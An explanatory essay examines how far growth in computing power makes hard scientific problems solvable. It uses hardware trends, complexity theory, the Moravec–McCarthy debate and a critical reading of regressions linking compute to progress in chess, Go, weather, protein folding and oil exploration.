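# Computing Power and Hard Scientific Problems: What Hardware Growth Makes Solvable and Where It Fails

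## The claim that computing power opens one field after another

Compute is the amount of calculation available for a problem or used on it. Meteorologists use it for forecasts, physicists for simulations, and AI companies for training models. The supply has grown enormously since the 1940s, and some researchers believe that this growth, more than any other input, makes hard problems solvable in one science after another.

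The hope that computers would advance many fields of science is about as old as computers themselves. *The co-evolution of computational physics and high-performance computing* (Dongarra and Keyes, 2024) recounts that in 1954 the physicist Enrico Fermi wrote to the rector of the University of Pisa that an electronic computer would be an instrument "from which all science and research activities would profit". The computer that Pisa then acquired did 6,700 operations a second.

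Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A machine's speed is the number of these operations it does per second, written FLOP/s. The fastest machines now reach exaflop/s speeds. An exaflop/s is a quintillion (10^18) operations per second (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

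Everything else that decides how well a calculation goes is method: the algorithm, the formulation of the problem, the approximations and the design of the model. For example, a person who reads a printed phone book of a million names from page one, at one name a second, needs about six days on average to find a given subscriber. Adding compute is like splitting the book among ten people, who need about fourteen hours. A better method uses the alphabetical order. One person opens the book in the middle, sees which half the name must be in, and repeats this with that half. This takes at most twenty looks, which is faster than ten thousand people reading line by line. But alphabetical order doesn't help to find the subscriber whose number ends in 4471, and only extra readers can speed up that search.

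### Three strengths of the claim

People hold the claim at quite different strengths, and it is easy to defend a mild version and then conclude a bold one.

1. More compute helps in many fields.
2. Compute has been the main driver of progress in those fields.
3. Enough compute will make nearly any scientific problem tractable, meaning solvable in practice at the size that matters, with the compute and time at hand.

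Hardly anyone disputes that compute helps. Researchers can test this claim in a given field by adding compute while keeping the method fixed, then checking whether the forecasts or designs improve. Fields that showed no improvement after a thousandfold increase would be evidence against the claim, but it would take many of them to refute it.

It is much harder to establish that computing power is the main driver. Compute and method have improved side by side for seventy years, so a rising curve of results could be due mainly to either. The cleanest test would run the old program on the new machine and the new program on the old machine. Compute deserves most of the credit if the old program achieves most of the improvement on the new machine, and method does if the new program achieves most of it on the old one. Even this test can be inconclusive, because some methods work well only on large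 machines, and researchers found some of them only because they had the compute to try many things.

A list of past successes cannot prove that nearly any problem will become tractable, because the claim is about problems nobody has solved yet. It would gain support if bigger machines kept solving problems that experts had written off, without any new idea. It would lose support if there were important problems for which the work grows so steeply with size that a million times more compute barely increases the size that can be solved, or for which the missing piece is a measurement nobody has made. Because the claim allows for exceptions, it would take a whole class of such problems, rather than just one, to weaken it much.

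### How fast compute has grown

The best-known description of this growth is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. It is an observation about the chip industry, not a law of nature. The popular version describes speed. In a paper on superhuman AI, written near the height of the trend, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the law as processor speed doubling every eighteen months (Bostrom, 1997). At that rate, a machine becomes about a hundred times faster in ten years.

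Supercomputers have roughly kept to this pace over the long run. Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked them by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a large system of linear equations. The leading machine of 1993 reached 59.7 billion FLOP/s, according to Dongarra and Keyes' chart. The leader in November 2026 is LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaFLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2026). That is about 37 million times faster, which averages to a factor of 1.7 a year over 33 years.

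The curve has flattened recently. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the slowdown to 2008, and TOP500 (2020) described a "flattening performance growth curve". Japan's Fugaku, which led the list that year, runs at 442 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s), so the top speed has risen only about fivefold in the six years since.

Linpack also overstates how fast the machines run many real applications. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine reaches 22 petaflop/s, or one percent of its Linpack speed, on a second test that is closer to the memory-intensive work of those applications.

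AI training is on another curve altogether. The research institute Epoch AI tracks the compute that goes into frontier language models, the most capable systems of their day, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its growth at a factor of five a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. So AI training gains in one year what the top supercomputer gained in the last six. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, that of the language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. LineShine at its Linpack speed would need seven years for that. (AI training gets by with less precise arithmetic, which chips can do much faster, so the comparison is a little unfair to LineShine.)

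The roughly fivefold annual growth in AI training compute comes mostly from higher spending, not cheaper chips. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, while the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Together these give a factor of 5.2, close to the observed growth. The periods don't match exactly, but measured in doublings, roughly three quarters of the growth comes from spending. Some of that spending pays for using the chips longer, since Epoch AI separately found that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. A laboratory with a flat budget benefits only from the cheaper chips. Using the fivefold figure to predict progress in, say, seismology therefore raises the question of who will pay for the seismologists' computing.

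### Raw power and the history of the claim in AI

Hans Moravec made the most forceful early case for this claim in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He was at Stanford, using a PDP-10 mainframe to try to make robots see.

The essay's central calculation compares the PDP-10 with human vision. The human optic nerve has a million fibres, so Moravec treated the eye's output as ten images a second, each with a million points. From the thickness of the visual cortex, Moravec guessed that the brain performs about a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, on each image. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this to 100,000, reasoning that a programmable computer could skip many of the operations. A separate estimate for the whole brain, based on 40 billion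 neurons switching up to a thousand times a second, gave a factor of about a million.

Moravec thought the gap could close in ten years. In 1976, a million dollars bought about a thousand small computers. The price of the same performance had been falling tenfold every five years, and Moravec expected the new microprocessors to make it fall a hundredfold in the next five. With a further tenfold fall in the five years after that, prices would drop a thousandfold over the decade, and a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million small computers.

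Moravec's best-remembered line, "With enough power anything will fly," simplifies his argument. He reasoned that an aeroplane with a weak engine needs near-perfect aerodynamics, whereas a strong engine can get a bad aeroplane into the air, and people can then learn from it. Faster computers would likewise let researchers run schemes that were then impractical, compare them by experiment and improve them. On this view, computing power matters largely because researchers need it to find the right method.

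John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, disagreed. In McCarthy (1976), *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, he doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false". He argued that if speed were the only thing missing, somebody should have been able to show the solution working slowly. If human vision takes a thousand operations per image and each takes a PDP-10 160 seconds, as Moravec's numbers suggested, the machine could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

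This is a good test in fields well beyond vision. If a field lacks only computing power, it should still have a program that works slowly, so having no working program suggests that the method is missing. Moravec's answer is that nobody develops a program by trial and error when each trial takes two days. McCarthy partly agreed, allowing that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase.

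The ten-year forecast failed. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how the predicted date moved first to about twenty years away and then to between 2020 and 2030, while the estimate of the brain's computing power rose from one trillion to a hundred trillion operations a second. By this account, the ten-year forecast assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme and the twenty-year forecast assumed an effort equal to that of the weapons laboratories, but AI received neither.

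*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes a "big freeze" in AI between 1960 and 1990. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, yet the typical AI program kept running at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) because the money behind each program shrank as fast as chips got cheaper. Programs that had run on one of the largest computers of the day gave way to programs that ran on a $1,000 personal computer. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer cars across country. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a mathematical conjecture by Herbert Robbins that had been open for sixty years.

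From this record Moravec concluded that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to its researchers. Using comparable robot vision programs, he estimated that matching the retina takes about 1,000 MIPS. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he calculated that human-level performance needs 100 million MIPS. His new forecast was that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

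The best evidence in Moravec's work that compute was the main driver of AI progress is that AI stalled while compute stood still and advanced when compute grew again. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the fields that had tracked hardware (chess, vision, speech and handwriting) were ones that many AI researchers had long avoided because they seemed to need more computing power than was available. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the shortage was knowledge, so progress in the fields they avoided is weak evidence about the others. Hanson also asked whether, if compute per researcher sets the pace, it would be better to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

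Moravec built a small model to address the question. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have adequate computing power in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have it in year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. He thus conceded that progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on computing power, and neither man had data on how the two trade off.

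The hardware half of the 1998 forecast has held up fairly well. A single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, does nearly a thousand trillion low-precision operations a second by Dongarra and Keyes' figures. Moravec's forecast was a hundred trillion instructions a second for $1,000, though the H100 costs far more than that and the two units are not quite the same. His estimate of the computing power needed for learning was far too low. He expected factories to train robot minds on machines perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the robot's own computer. Such a machine would need more than 150 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4.

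In December 2025 Samuel Albanie, in *Reflections on 2025*, revived Moravec's argument under the name "Compute Theory of Everything". According to Dahl's *AI's Reluctant Believer*, the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang used the same phrase in a letter that year. Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing specialised computer vision systems, and in early 2021 a simple system trained with far more compute beat them. He reads Moravec's two papers and Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" as the theory that explains this result, and expects the coming hardware to advance AI much further.

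The "everything" in the name is broader than Albanie's evidence, which is about AI and draws heavily on the experience of engineers whom a model surprised in their own field. That evidence supports compute as the main driver in computer vision and perhaps in AI generally. Extending the claim to other sciences requires a further step, in which compute produces capable AI and the AI then does the science or engineering. Albanie takes that step and expects AI to make software and hardware radically cheaper, but he doesn't think it removes every obstacle. In Britain's infrastructure projects, he expects the bottleneck to move from engineering to decision-making and coordination.

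In *Blind faith in Moore's Law sometimes leads to dead ends*, John Naughton objects that whenever AI fails at some task, its advocates reply that Moore's law will eventually supply the necessary computing power. He grants that this is sometimes true. But the advocates assume that faster machines can solve every problem, and Naughton thinks some problems "are almost certainly not computable".

He gives no example of an uncomputable problem, and the strength of his objection depends on what he means by the word. In the strict sense, a problem is uncomputable if no program could solve it in general, however long it ran. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that such problems exist, but weather and protein folding are not usually thought to be among them, so in this sense the objection doesn't apply to most of what scientists want from computers. The objection is stronger if the word also covers problems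 that are computable in principle but need more steps than any machine will ever take, or problems for which nobody yet knows what to tell the machine to compute. Such problems are consistent with the view that compute has driven most of the progress so far, but they seriously undermine the belief that enough of it will make nearly any problem tractable.

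## How much larger a problem extra computing power can solve

A computable problem can still be impractical to solve, because the number of steps may grow much faster than the size of the problem. Computer scientists describe this growth with a function, T(n), the number of operations a given method needs for a problem of size n. An astronomer who compares each of n stars with every other star makes about n^2/2 comparisons. An engineer who tries every on/off setting of n switches has 2^n settings to try. A courier who tries every order of visiting n addresses has n! orders to try (n factorial, or 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × n).

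How quickly the number of steps grows with the size of a problem depends on the method used to solve it. In the phone book example, reading line by line takes n/2 looks on average, while repeated halving takes about log2 n (the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1).

The solvable size is the largest problem size n that a method can handle within C operations. Setting the number of operations the method needs equal to C and solving for n gives this size. If the method needs n^3 operations, the solvable size is the cube root of C, so eight times the compute doubles it. If the method needs 2^n operations, the solvable size is log2 C, so eight times the compute adds three. In general, m times the compute multiplies the solvable size by m^(1/k) when the method needs n^k operations (polynomial growth), but only adds log2 m when it needs 2^n (exponential growth). The gain is smaller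 still when the number of operations grows super-exponentially, as n! does, eventually exceeding any constant raised to the power n.

The table shows how much larger a problem a millionfold rise in compute can solve, from 10^19 to 10^25 operations. At its Linpack speed, the supercomputer LineShine would perform 10^19 operations in under five seconds and 10^25 in 53 days.

| Cost function | Solvable size with 10^19 operations | Solvable size with 10^25 operations | Gain |
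|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10^19 | 10^25 | 1,000,000 times |
| n^2 | 3.2 billion | 3.2 trillion | 1,000 times |
| n^3 | 2.15 million | 215 million | 100 times |
| n^4 | 56,000 | 1.8 million | 32 times |
| n^10 | 79 | 316 | 4 times |
| 2^n | 63 | 83 | 20 more |
| n! | 20 | 24 | 4 more |
| 2^(n^2) | 7 | 9 | 2 more |
| 2^(2^n) | 5 | 6 | 1 more |

When a problem of size n takes 2^n operations, a millionfold increase in computing power adds about 20 to the solvable size, whatever the starting size. In Adelphi University's *Growth Rates*, going from a thousand operations to a billion raises the solvable size from 10 to 30. The proportional gain is therefore smaller for larger problems. In Chalmers' *Growth rates*, a program that handles size 1,000 in an hour handles 1,003 on a machine ten times faster. When a problem takes n! operations, the absolute gain also shrinks as the starting size grows. Going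 from a thousand operations to a billion adds six (from 6 to 12), whereas the increase shown in the table adds four.

A single field can have methods from both ends of this table. In quantum chemistry, according to *From digital hype to analogue reality* (Coveney and Highfield, 2020), even the fastest and roughest methods require computation that grows as N^4 or faster, where N is the number of orbitals in the calculation (roughly, the functions that describe where the electrons can be). For the most accurate methods, it grows factorially. A millionfold increase in computing power could therefore let a chemist handle 32 times as many orbitals with an N^4 method, but only a handful more with the most accurate methods.

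### What steady growth in compute buys

Computing budgets don't usually grow a millionfold at once. Suppose instead that the budget starts at C0 and doubles every d years. After t years, it is C(t) = C0 × 2^(t/d).

If computing power doubles every d years and a method needs n^k computing steps for a problem of size n, the solvable size doubles every k × d years. It therefore also grows exponentially, but more slowly than computing power when k is greater than 1. At the eighteen-month doubling of the popular Moore's law, the solvable size doubles every four and a half years for n^3 and every six years for n^4. Such a method can eventually solve a problem of any size, as long as computing power keeps doubling.

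If solving a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, each doubling of computing power adds one to the largest solvable size. Exponential hardware growth therefore increases that size linearly, by two every three years at the Moore's law pace.

When the compute a problem requires grows faster than exponentially with its size, each increase in the solvable size takes longer than the last. If a problem of size n requires n! operations, going from n to n + 1 takes n + 1 times the compute, so going from 24 to 25 takes seven years and going from 99 to 100 takes ten. If it requires 2^(n^2) operations, the solvable size grows roughly as the square root of time, and going from 9 to 10 takes more than 28 years. If it requires 2^(2^n) operations, each increase of one in n squares the number of operations, and the solvable size grows only as the logarithm of time. Going from 6 to 7 takes 64 doublings of compute,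 or 96 years, and going from 7 to 8 takes another 192 years.

The top supercomputer's speed has risen 37-million-fold since 1993. That increase multiplies the largest solvable problem size, n, by about 330 if the number of steps grows as n^3, but adds only 25 to n if it grows as 2^n. Lately the additions have come more slowly. TOP500 (2022) listed Frontier at 1.102 exaflop/s in June 2022, and the list's top speed took four years to double from there, which lets the engineer who tries every setting handle one more switch. Even the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI finds in frontier AI training compute would add only 2.3 switches a year.

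These figures also assume that a method can use all of a machine's operations. For decades this was nearly automatic, because each processor was faster than the last. Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) dates the end of that period to 2005. Until then, smaller transistors had switched faster without drawing more power overall. After that, higher clock speeds would have produced more heat than cheap cooling could remove, so engineers put more processor cores on each chip instead. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 GHz, according to TOP500 (2026), slower than Frontier's main processors, which run at 2 GHz. LineShine has nearly 13.8 million cores, but a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one can use only one core.

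Many problems can be split into parts that run in parallel. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) put the typical speedup from doing this at 10 to 100 times on personal computers and up to about a million times on supercomputers. But splitting the work doesn't reduce the total, which still grows just as steeply with problem size.

### P, NP and the time hierarchy theorem

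The work needed to solve a problem may grow steeply with the problem's size only because nobody has found a better method yet. In complexity theory, computer scientists therefore study how much work a problem requires with the best possible method.

The class P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. Whether a school can schedule its classes without a clash is in NP because a proposed timetable is easy to check, though finding one may be hard. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time" and includes all of P. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP.

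Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Because it is unproved, Li and colleagues write that an NP-hard problem has no exact polynomial-time algorithm "unless P = NP". A scientist who learns that a problem is NP-hard has good reason, though not proof, to expect faster machines to do little for the hardest large cases.

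For any reasonable time limit, there are problems that a computer can solve with somewhat more time but that no method can solve within the limit. This is roughly the time hierarchy theorem, which doesn't depend on any conjecture. Richard Stearns and Juris Hartmanis proved the first version in 1965.

The proof assumes that a fast method exists and derives a contradiction. The problem is to decide whether a program, given its own text of n characters as input, answers "yes" within 2^n steps. A computer can decide this by running the program for 2^n steps. Suppose there were a much faster method, taking n^3 steps, for example. Someone could then write a program that applies the fast method to any text it receives and gives the opposite answer. Given its own text, this program answers "no" if the fast method returns "yes", and "yes" if it returns "no". The program finishes well within 2^n steps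 if its text is long enough, which padding can always ensure. The fast method is therefore wrong about this program, so no such method can exist.

Some problems therefore take exponential time under every possible method, so neither faster hardware nor better algorithms will make their large cases tractable. The theorem also implies that there are problems in P that no method can solve in n^100 steps. It rules out the idea that enough compute makes every problem tractable, but it is much weaker evidence against the idea that enough compute makes nearly any scientific problem tractable, because the problem in the proof is an artificial one about programs. The theorem doesn't show whether protein folding resembles that problem.

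Li and colleagues apply the theorem to AI. A neural network of a given size does a fixed number of calculations per answer, or a multiple of that number if it reasons at length first. They infer that it can only approximate the answer to a problem whose exact solution requires more calculations than that.

### Worst cases, typical cases and bad polynomials

These results nearly always describe the worst case, meaning the amount of computation needed to solve the hardest possible problem of size n. Scientists seldom have to solve that problem.

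The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops, is NP-hard, and every known exact method takes exponential time or longer. Yet Li and colleagues cite an exact solution for a tour of 85,900 stops that took 136 CPU-years. At two or three billion operations a second, that is about 10^19 operations, the smaller budget in the table. With that many operations, a method that needed 2^n operations for n stops could solve a tour of only 63 stops. The 85,900-stop solution relied on analysis specific to that tour, so another tour of the same size may be harder to solve.

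Some hard problems are easy in practice for a clear reason. Parameterized complexity, an approach described in *Computational complexity theory*, measures a problem by a second number, k, as well as by its size. Suppose a company wants to monitor all n cables of a network by placing devices at no more than k junctions. Any unmonitored cable needs a device at one of its two ends, so a program can try each end in turn and then move on to the next unmonitored cable. With k devices to place, it follows at most 2^k branches of about n steps each, or about 2^k × n steps in total. For a million cables and 20 devices, that is about 10^12 operations, which a laptop can do in minutes. For 60 devices it is about 10^24, which would take LineShine six days. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of devices but only in proportion to the number of cables.

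Typical cases can also be as hard as the worst case. Encryption, for example, depends on randomly chosen keys usually being hard to crack. A worst-case result therefore doesn't establish how hard a problem will be on a researcher's own data, and often the only way to find out is to run a program on them.

A polynomial running time does not guarantee that a problem is tractable, although computer scientists have used P as a rough definition of "tractable" since the 1960s. One table from the University of Maryland compares a method that takes 10n^5 operations with one that takes 2^n/100, on a computer doing a billion operations a second. In one second, they can solve problems of almost the same size, 40 and 37. In a year, the polynomial method reaches 1,300 and the exponential one 61.

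An exponential method can even be faster than a polynomial one at every practical size. UBC's *Understanding Time Complexity* correctly warns that exponential growth explodes even when the base is small, giving the example of a population that grows by 1.33% a year and is 550,000 times larger after a thousand years. But with 10^19 operations, a method that takes 1.0133^n operations can still solve a problem of size 3,300 or so, whereas one that takes n^10 can only reach size 79. The polynomial method needs fewer operations only above a size of about 6,700, where either method would take LineShine some 2.5 trillion years.

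Large constant factors matter in a similar way, but hardware can make up for moderate ones. A method that takes 1000n^3 operations needs a machine a thousand times faster to match one that takes n^3, and supercomputers have sped up by much more than that since 1993. If the constant were 10^30, LineShine would need over 14,000 years for a problem of size one.

### When it pays to wait for a faster machine

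If computers keep getting faster, delaying the start of a long calculation may be the quickest way to finish it. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) shows when this is true. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

Suppose that a job would take J months on a computer bought today, and that the speed available for the same money doubles every 18 months. Someone who waits w months and then buys a computer finishes after

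w + J × 2^(−w/18) months.

The second term is the running time on the new machine. Each extra month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the run by about 3.85% (ln 2 divided by 18), which is about one month for a 26-month run. A longer job therefore finishes earliest if it starts when new hardware has cut its running time to 26 months. Any job that takes less than 26 months on today's machine should start today.

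A job that would take ten years on a current machine finishes soonest if its owner waits 40 months and buys a machine 4.6 times faster. The new machine finishes the job in 26 months, for a total of five and a half years. In Gottbrath and colleagues' own, more modest example, a 41.2-month job started after a year of "goofing around" still finishes 3.25 months early.

*Simulations* (2012) uses the same formula in a passage on when not to compute, with the 26 months written as 2.17 years. The effect was real while Moore's law held. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which cites the 26-month rule, describes a parallel computer built for a single project. It reports that processor speeds quadrupled soon after the machine was finished, so a new one with only 16 processors could have matched it.

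Slower progress makes waiting less attractive. The job length above which waiting helps is always 1.44 times the doubling time, so it rises from 26 months to 69 if speed doubles only every four years, as it has at the top of the supercomputer list since 2022. The best possible wait would then finish the ten-year job 13 months sooner, instead of 54, and the 41-month job should start at once. (The supercomputer list doesn't account for price, so this is only an illustration.) Buyers have already adjusted to slower progress. According to the Simons Foundation article, laboratories often retired systems after three years, when new ones might be four times faster for the same power, but manufacturers now often sell systems with five years of support.

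For AI chips, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, which gives a threshold of 29 months. But the formula assumes smooth progress, and Epoch AI finds that the gains came in spurts. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips replaced the previous one. Someone who began waiting in early 2023 would have gained little in the first year.

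Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the same reasoning to AI companies that want as much training compute as possible by a fixed deadline. If only hardware improves, the best run length is again 1.44 times the doubling time, or 3.55 years on their figures. Better training methods are another reason to wait, because a company may have to settle on its method at the start of a run. Including them cut the best run length to 1.2 years. With newer estimates, in which hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, Epoch AI puts the best run length at 8.6 months and expects frontier training runs to reach it around 2027. Companies that rent their chips can instead wait until just before the deadline and then use many more chips for a short time.

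In all these calculations, a computation has no value until it finishes. But a researcher who starts early may find a mistake in the first week, and, as Moravec argued, people need to run programs to learn how to improve them.

Waiting for faster computers can greatly shorten a single enormous job, but it helps much less when the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Trying every combination of settings for 100 on-off switches, at one operation each, would take LineShine about 18,000 years. If speed doubled every 18 months, someone who waited for the best time to start could finish in 22 years, including the wait. But each extra switch doubles the work, which delays the finish by one doubling time. With 200 switches, the answer would come after about 172 years, or about 450 if speed doubled only every four years.

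## Measured returns to computing power in five fields

Most fields measure progress by the quality of their results, not by the size of the largest problem they can solve. Weather services, for example, track forecast errors, and oil companies count dry wells. To measure how such results improve with computing power, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration for *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*.

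For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance and the logarithm of computing power:

performance = a + b × log10(C)

Here C is computing power and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in it. R² is the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. It is 100% if every data point lies on the line, and 0% if the line predicts performance no better than the average does.

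Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is a ten-to-one favorite. The chess data run from 1957 to 2019, with positions searched per second as the measure of compute. The Go data start in 1990. Thompson and colleagues worked out each Go program's rating from its human opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones.

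The weather data come from NOAA, the US agency responsible for forecasts. Its average error for temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Protein-folding programs predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein, and a contest called CASP scores them from 0 to 100 by comparing their predictions with laboratory measurements. Oil companies send seismic waves into the ground and compute the structure of the rock from the echoes. The oil data cover BP's exploratory offshore wells and are adjusted because drilling gets harder as the easy places run out.

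| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Change per tenfold rise in compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error three days ahead | 22 | −0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | CASP score (0 to 100) | 5 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | BP's drilling success rate | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

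For forecasts four to seven days ahead, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a reduction in error of 0.30 to 0.36 degrees, with R² between 73% and 92%. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power "explains" 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields, and that in most of them it mattered at least as much as all other factors combined.

### Exponential input for linear output

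When performance rises with the logarithm of compute, increasing compute from 1 unit to 10 improves performance as much as increasing it from 1 million to 10 million. Steady progress therefore needs exponential growth in compute, as it does for problems that take 2^n steps.

In the weather data, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces error by a third of a degree, so reducing it by a full degree takes about a thousand times the computing power. NOAA's computing power grew by about 48% a year between 1956 and 2017. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 18 years. It would take 26 years at the recent pace of the fastest supercomputers, and about 73 at 10% a year. If NOAA added the same amount of computing power every year, each further degree would take a thousand times as long as the one before.

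Falling chip prices have made this affordable. Thompson and colleagues worry that once prices stop falling, the cost of each improvement will rise as fast as the compute it needs. Some improvements would still be worth buying. Thompson and colleagues cite an average cost of $650 million for an offshore well, so raising the drilling success rate by one percentage point saves about $6.5 million per well.

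How poor the returns look also depends on the units. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which Thompson co-wrote, points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. The odds between two players are the ratio of their playing strengths, and 400 Elo points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. A gain of 242 points therefore makes a program about four times as strong, enough to score 80% against an opponent it used to break even with. In these units, strength grows as roughly the 0.6th power of compute, which is a much better return than "exponential input for linear output" suggests. But more compute doesn't help anyone who only wants to beat the human world champion, because a cheap phone can already do that.

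It is also unclear from the data whether the relation is logarithmic. Thompson and colleagues contrast it with the power laws that economists usually assume, but power laws they fitted to the same records did about as well. The power-law fits had an R² of 92% for three-day forecasts and 63% for Go, compared with 94% and 49% for the logarithmic fits. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the power-law fit uses the logarithm of performance. The two formulas give very different results when extrapolated. After another billionfold increase in compute, the three-day error would fall from 3.0 degrees to almost zero under the logarithmic fit, but only to about 1.4 degrees under the power law.

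### Two trends that rise together

R² does not measure the share of progress due to computing power, because it cannot separate the effects of two steady trends. Suppose a field improves by ten points a year, five from faster machines and five from better methods, while its computing power rises tenfold every ten years. A regression on computing power alone would give a gain of 100 points per tenfold increase, twice the true effect, with an R² near 100%.

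The coefficients in the table are close to what the trends alone would give. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year, and their computing power rose tenfold about every seven years. Multiplying the two gives about 270 points per tenfold increase, compared with 242 in the regression. The same calculation for three-day forecasts gives 0.37 degrees, compared with 0.33 in the regression.

In the weather data, the calendar year accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power. Anything else that improved steadily over the period, such as satellites or the equations in the models, would therefore fit the forecast errors nearly as well as computing power does. The same difficulty arises in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that better algorithms and more compute tend to arrive together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

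Thompson and colleagues partly accept this. In their conclusion, they credit "computing power (and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". That claim is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because it counts any method that needed a bigger machine as a contribution of computing power.

A standard remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, to test whether performance improved more when compute rose more. Thompson and colleagues do this in an appendix, and most of the results shrink. In chess, the gain per tenfold increase in compute falls from 242 Elo points to 93, with a standard error of 55 and an R² of 3%. BP's gain falls from 43 percentage points to 22. The Go result is the most robust, at 209 points, though its R² drops to 24%. For weather, only the three-day forecasts still show a clear effect, of 0.21 degrees. The protein estimate rises slightly to 7.5 points,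 but it is based on only four changes.

They reply that this test is demanding because designers may need years to make full use of a new machine. That is fair, and year-to-year changes are also noisy, so the weak results don't mean that compute was unimportant. But the results suggest that the high percentages come largely from the shared trend.

The data on protein folding are also sparse. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on the subject but found usable compute figures for only five models, including both versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold. They had to estimate the figure for the first AlphaFold from that of another program. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the gain per tenfold increase in compute runs from about 2 to 11 points.

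The researchers had planned to study four oil companies. They dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its success rate kept jumping between 0% and 100%, which they didn't believe. That left only BP. They estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power added 43 percentage points to BP's success rate, so the 200,000-fold increase between 1999 and 2020 should have added 228 points. They also estimated that the growing difficulty of drilling lowered the rate by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the period. Huge effects that nearly cancel are a common symptom of a regression that can't separate two similar trends, so the size of the computing effect isn't reliable, though its direction may well be right.

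The weather record has a different problem, because it measures the work of human forecasters as well as computer models. It comes from NOAA's Weather Prediction Center (WPC), whose *Annual Mean Absolute Error Charts* describe the errors of the centre's own forecasts. The forecasters use machine predictions as guidance, and until 1995 their main guidance was the Klein-Lewis forecast. Part of the improvement since 1972 may therefore come from better guidance methods or from the forecasters themselves.

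### The case for causation

Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments rather than on the regressions, arguing that engineers in all five fields have tested more computing power and shown that it improves results. NOAA, for example, can let a calculation that has to finish in one hour run for two. If the forecast improves, the result helps to justify buying a machine that does the longer calculation within the hour.

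This is good evidence that compute helps, because the test holds the rest of the system fixed, which the historical data can't do. But such a test measures the benefit of the next doubling for one particular model, and Thompson and colleagues don't report how large the benefits were. To get from "doubling the running time improved this forecast" to "compute explains 94% of the improvement since 1972", we would need to know what the other changes contributed.

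Their second argument is that organisations would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers without believing that the machines improved results. The spending shows that buyers expected enough benefit to cover the price, though buyers can be wrong. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from compute and how much from method, because a company with a better seismic algorithm also has more reason to buy a computer that can run it. The argument is also weaker for chess after 1997, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledge, because spending on chess hardware fell once Deep Blue had beaten the world champion.

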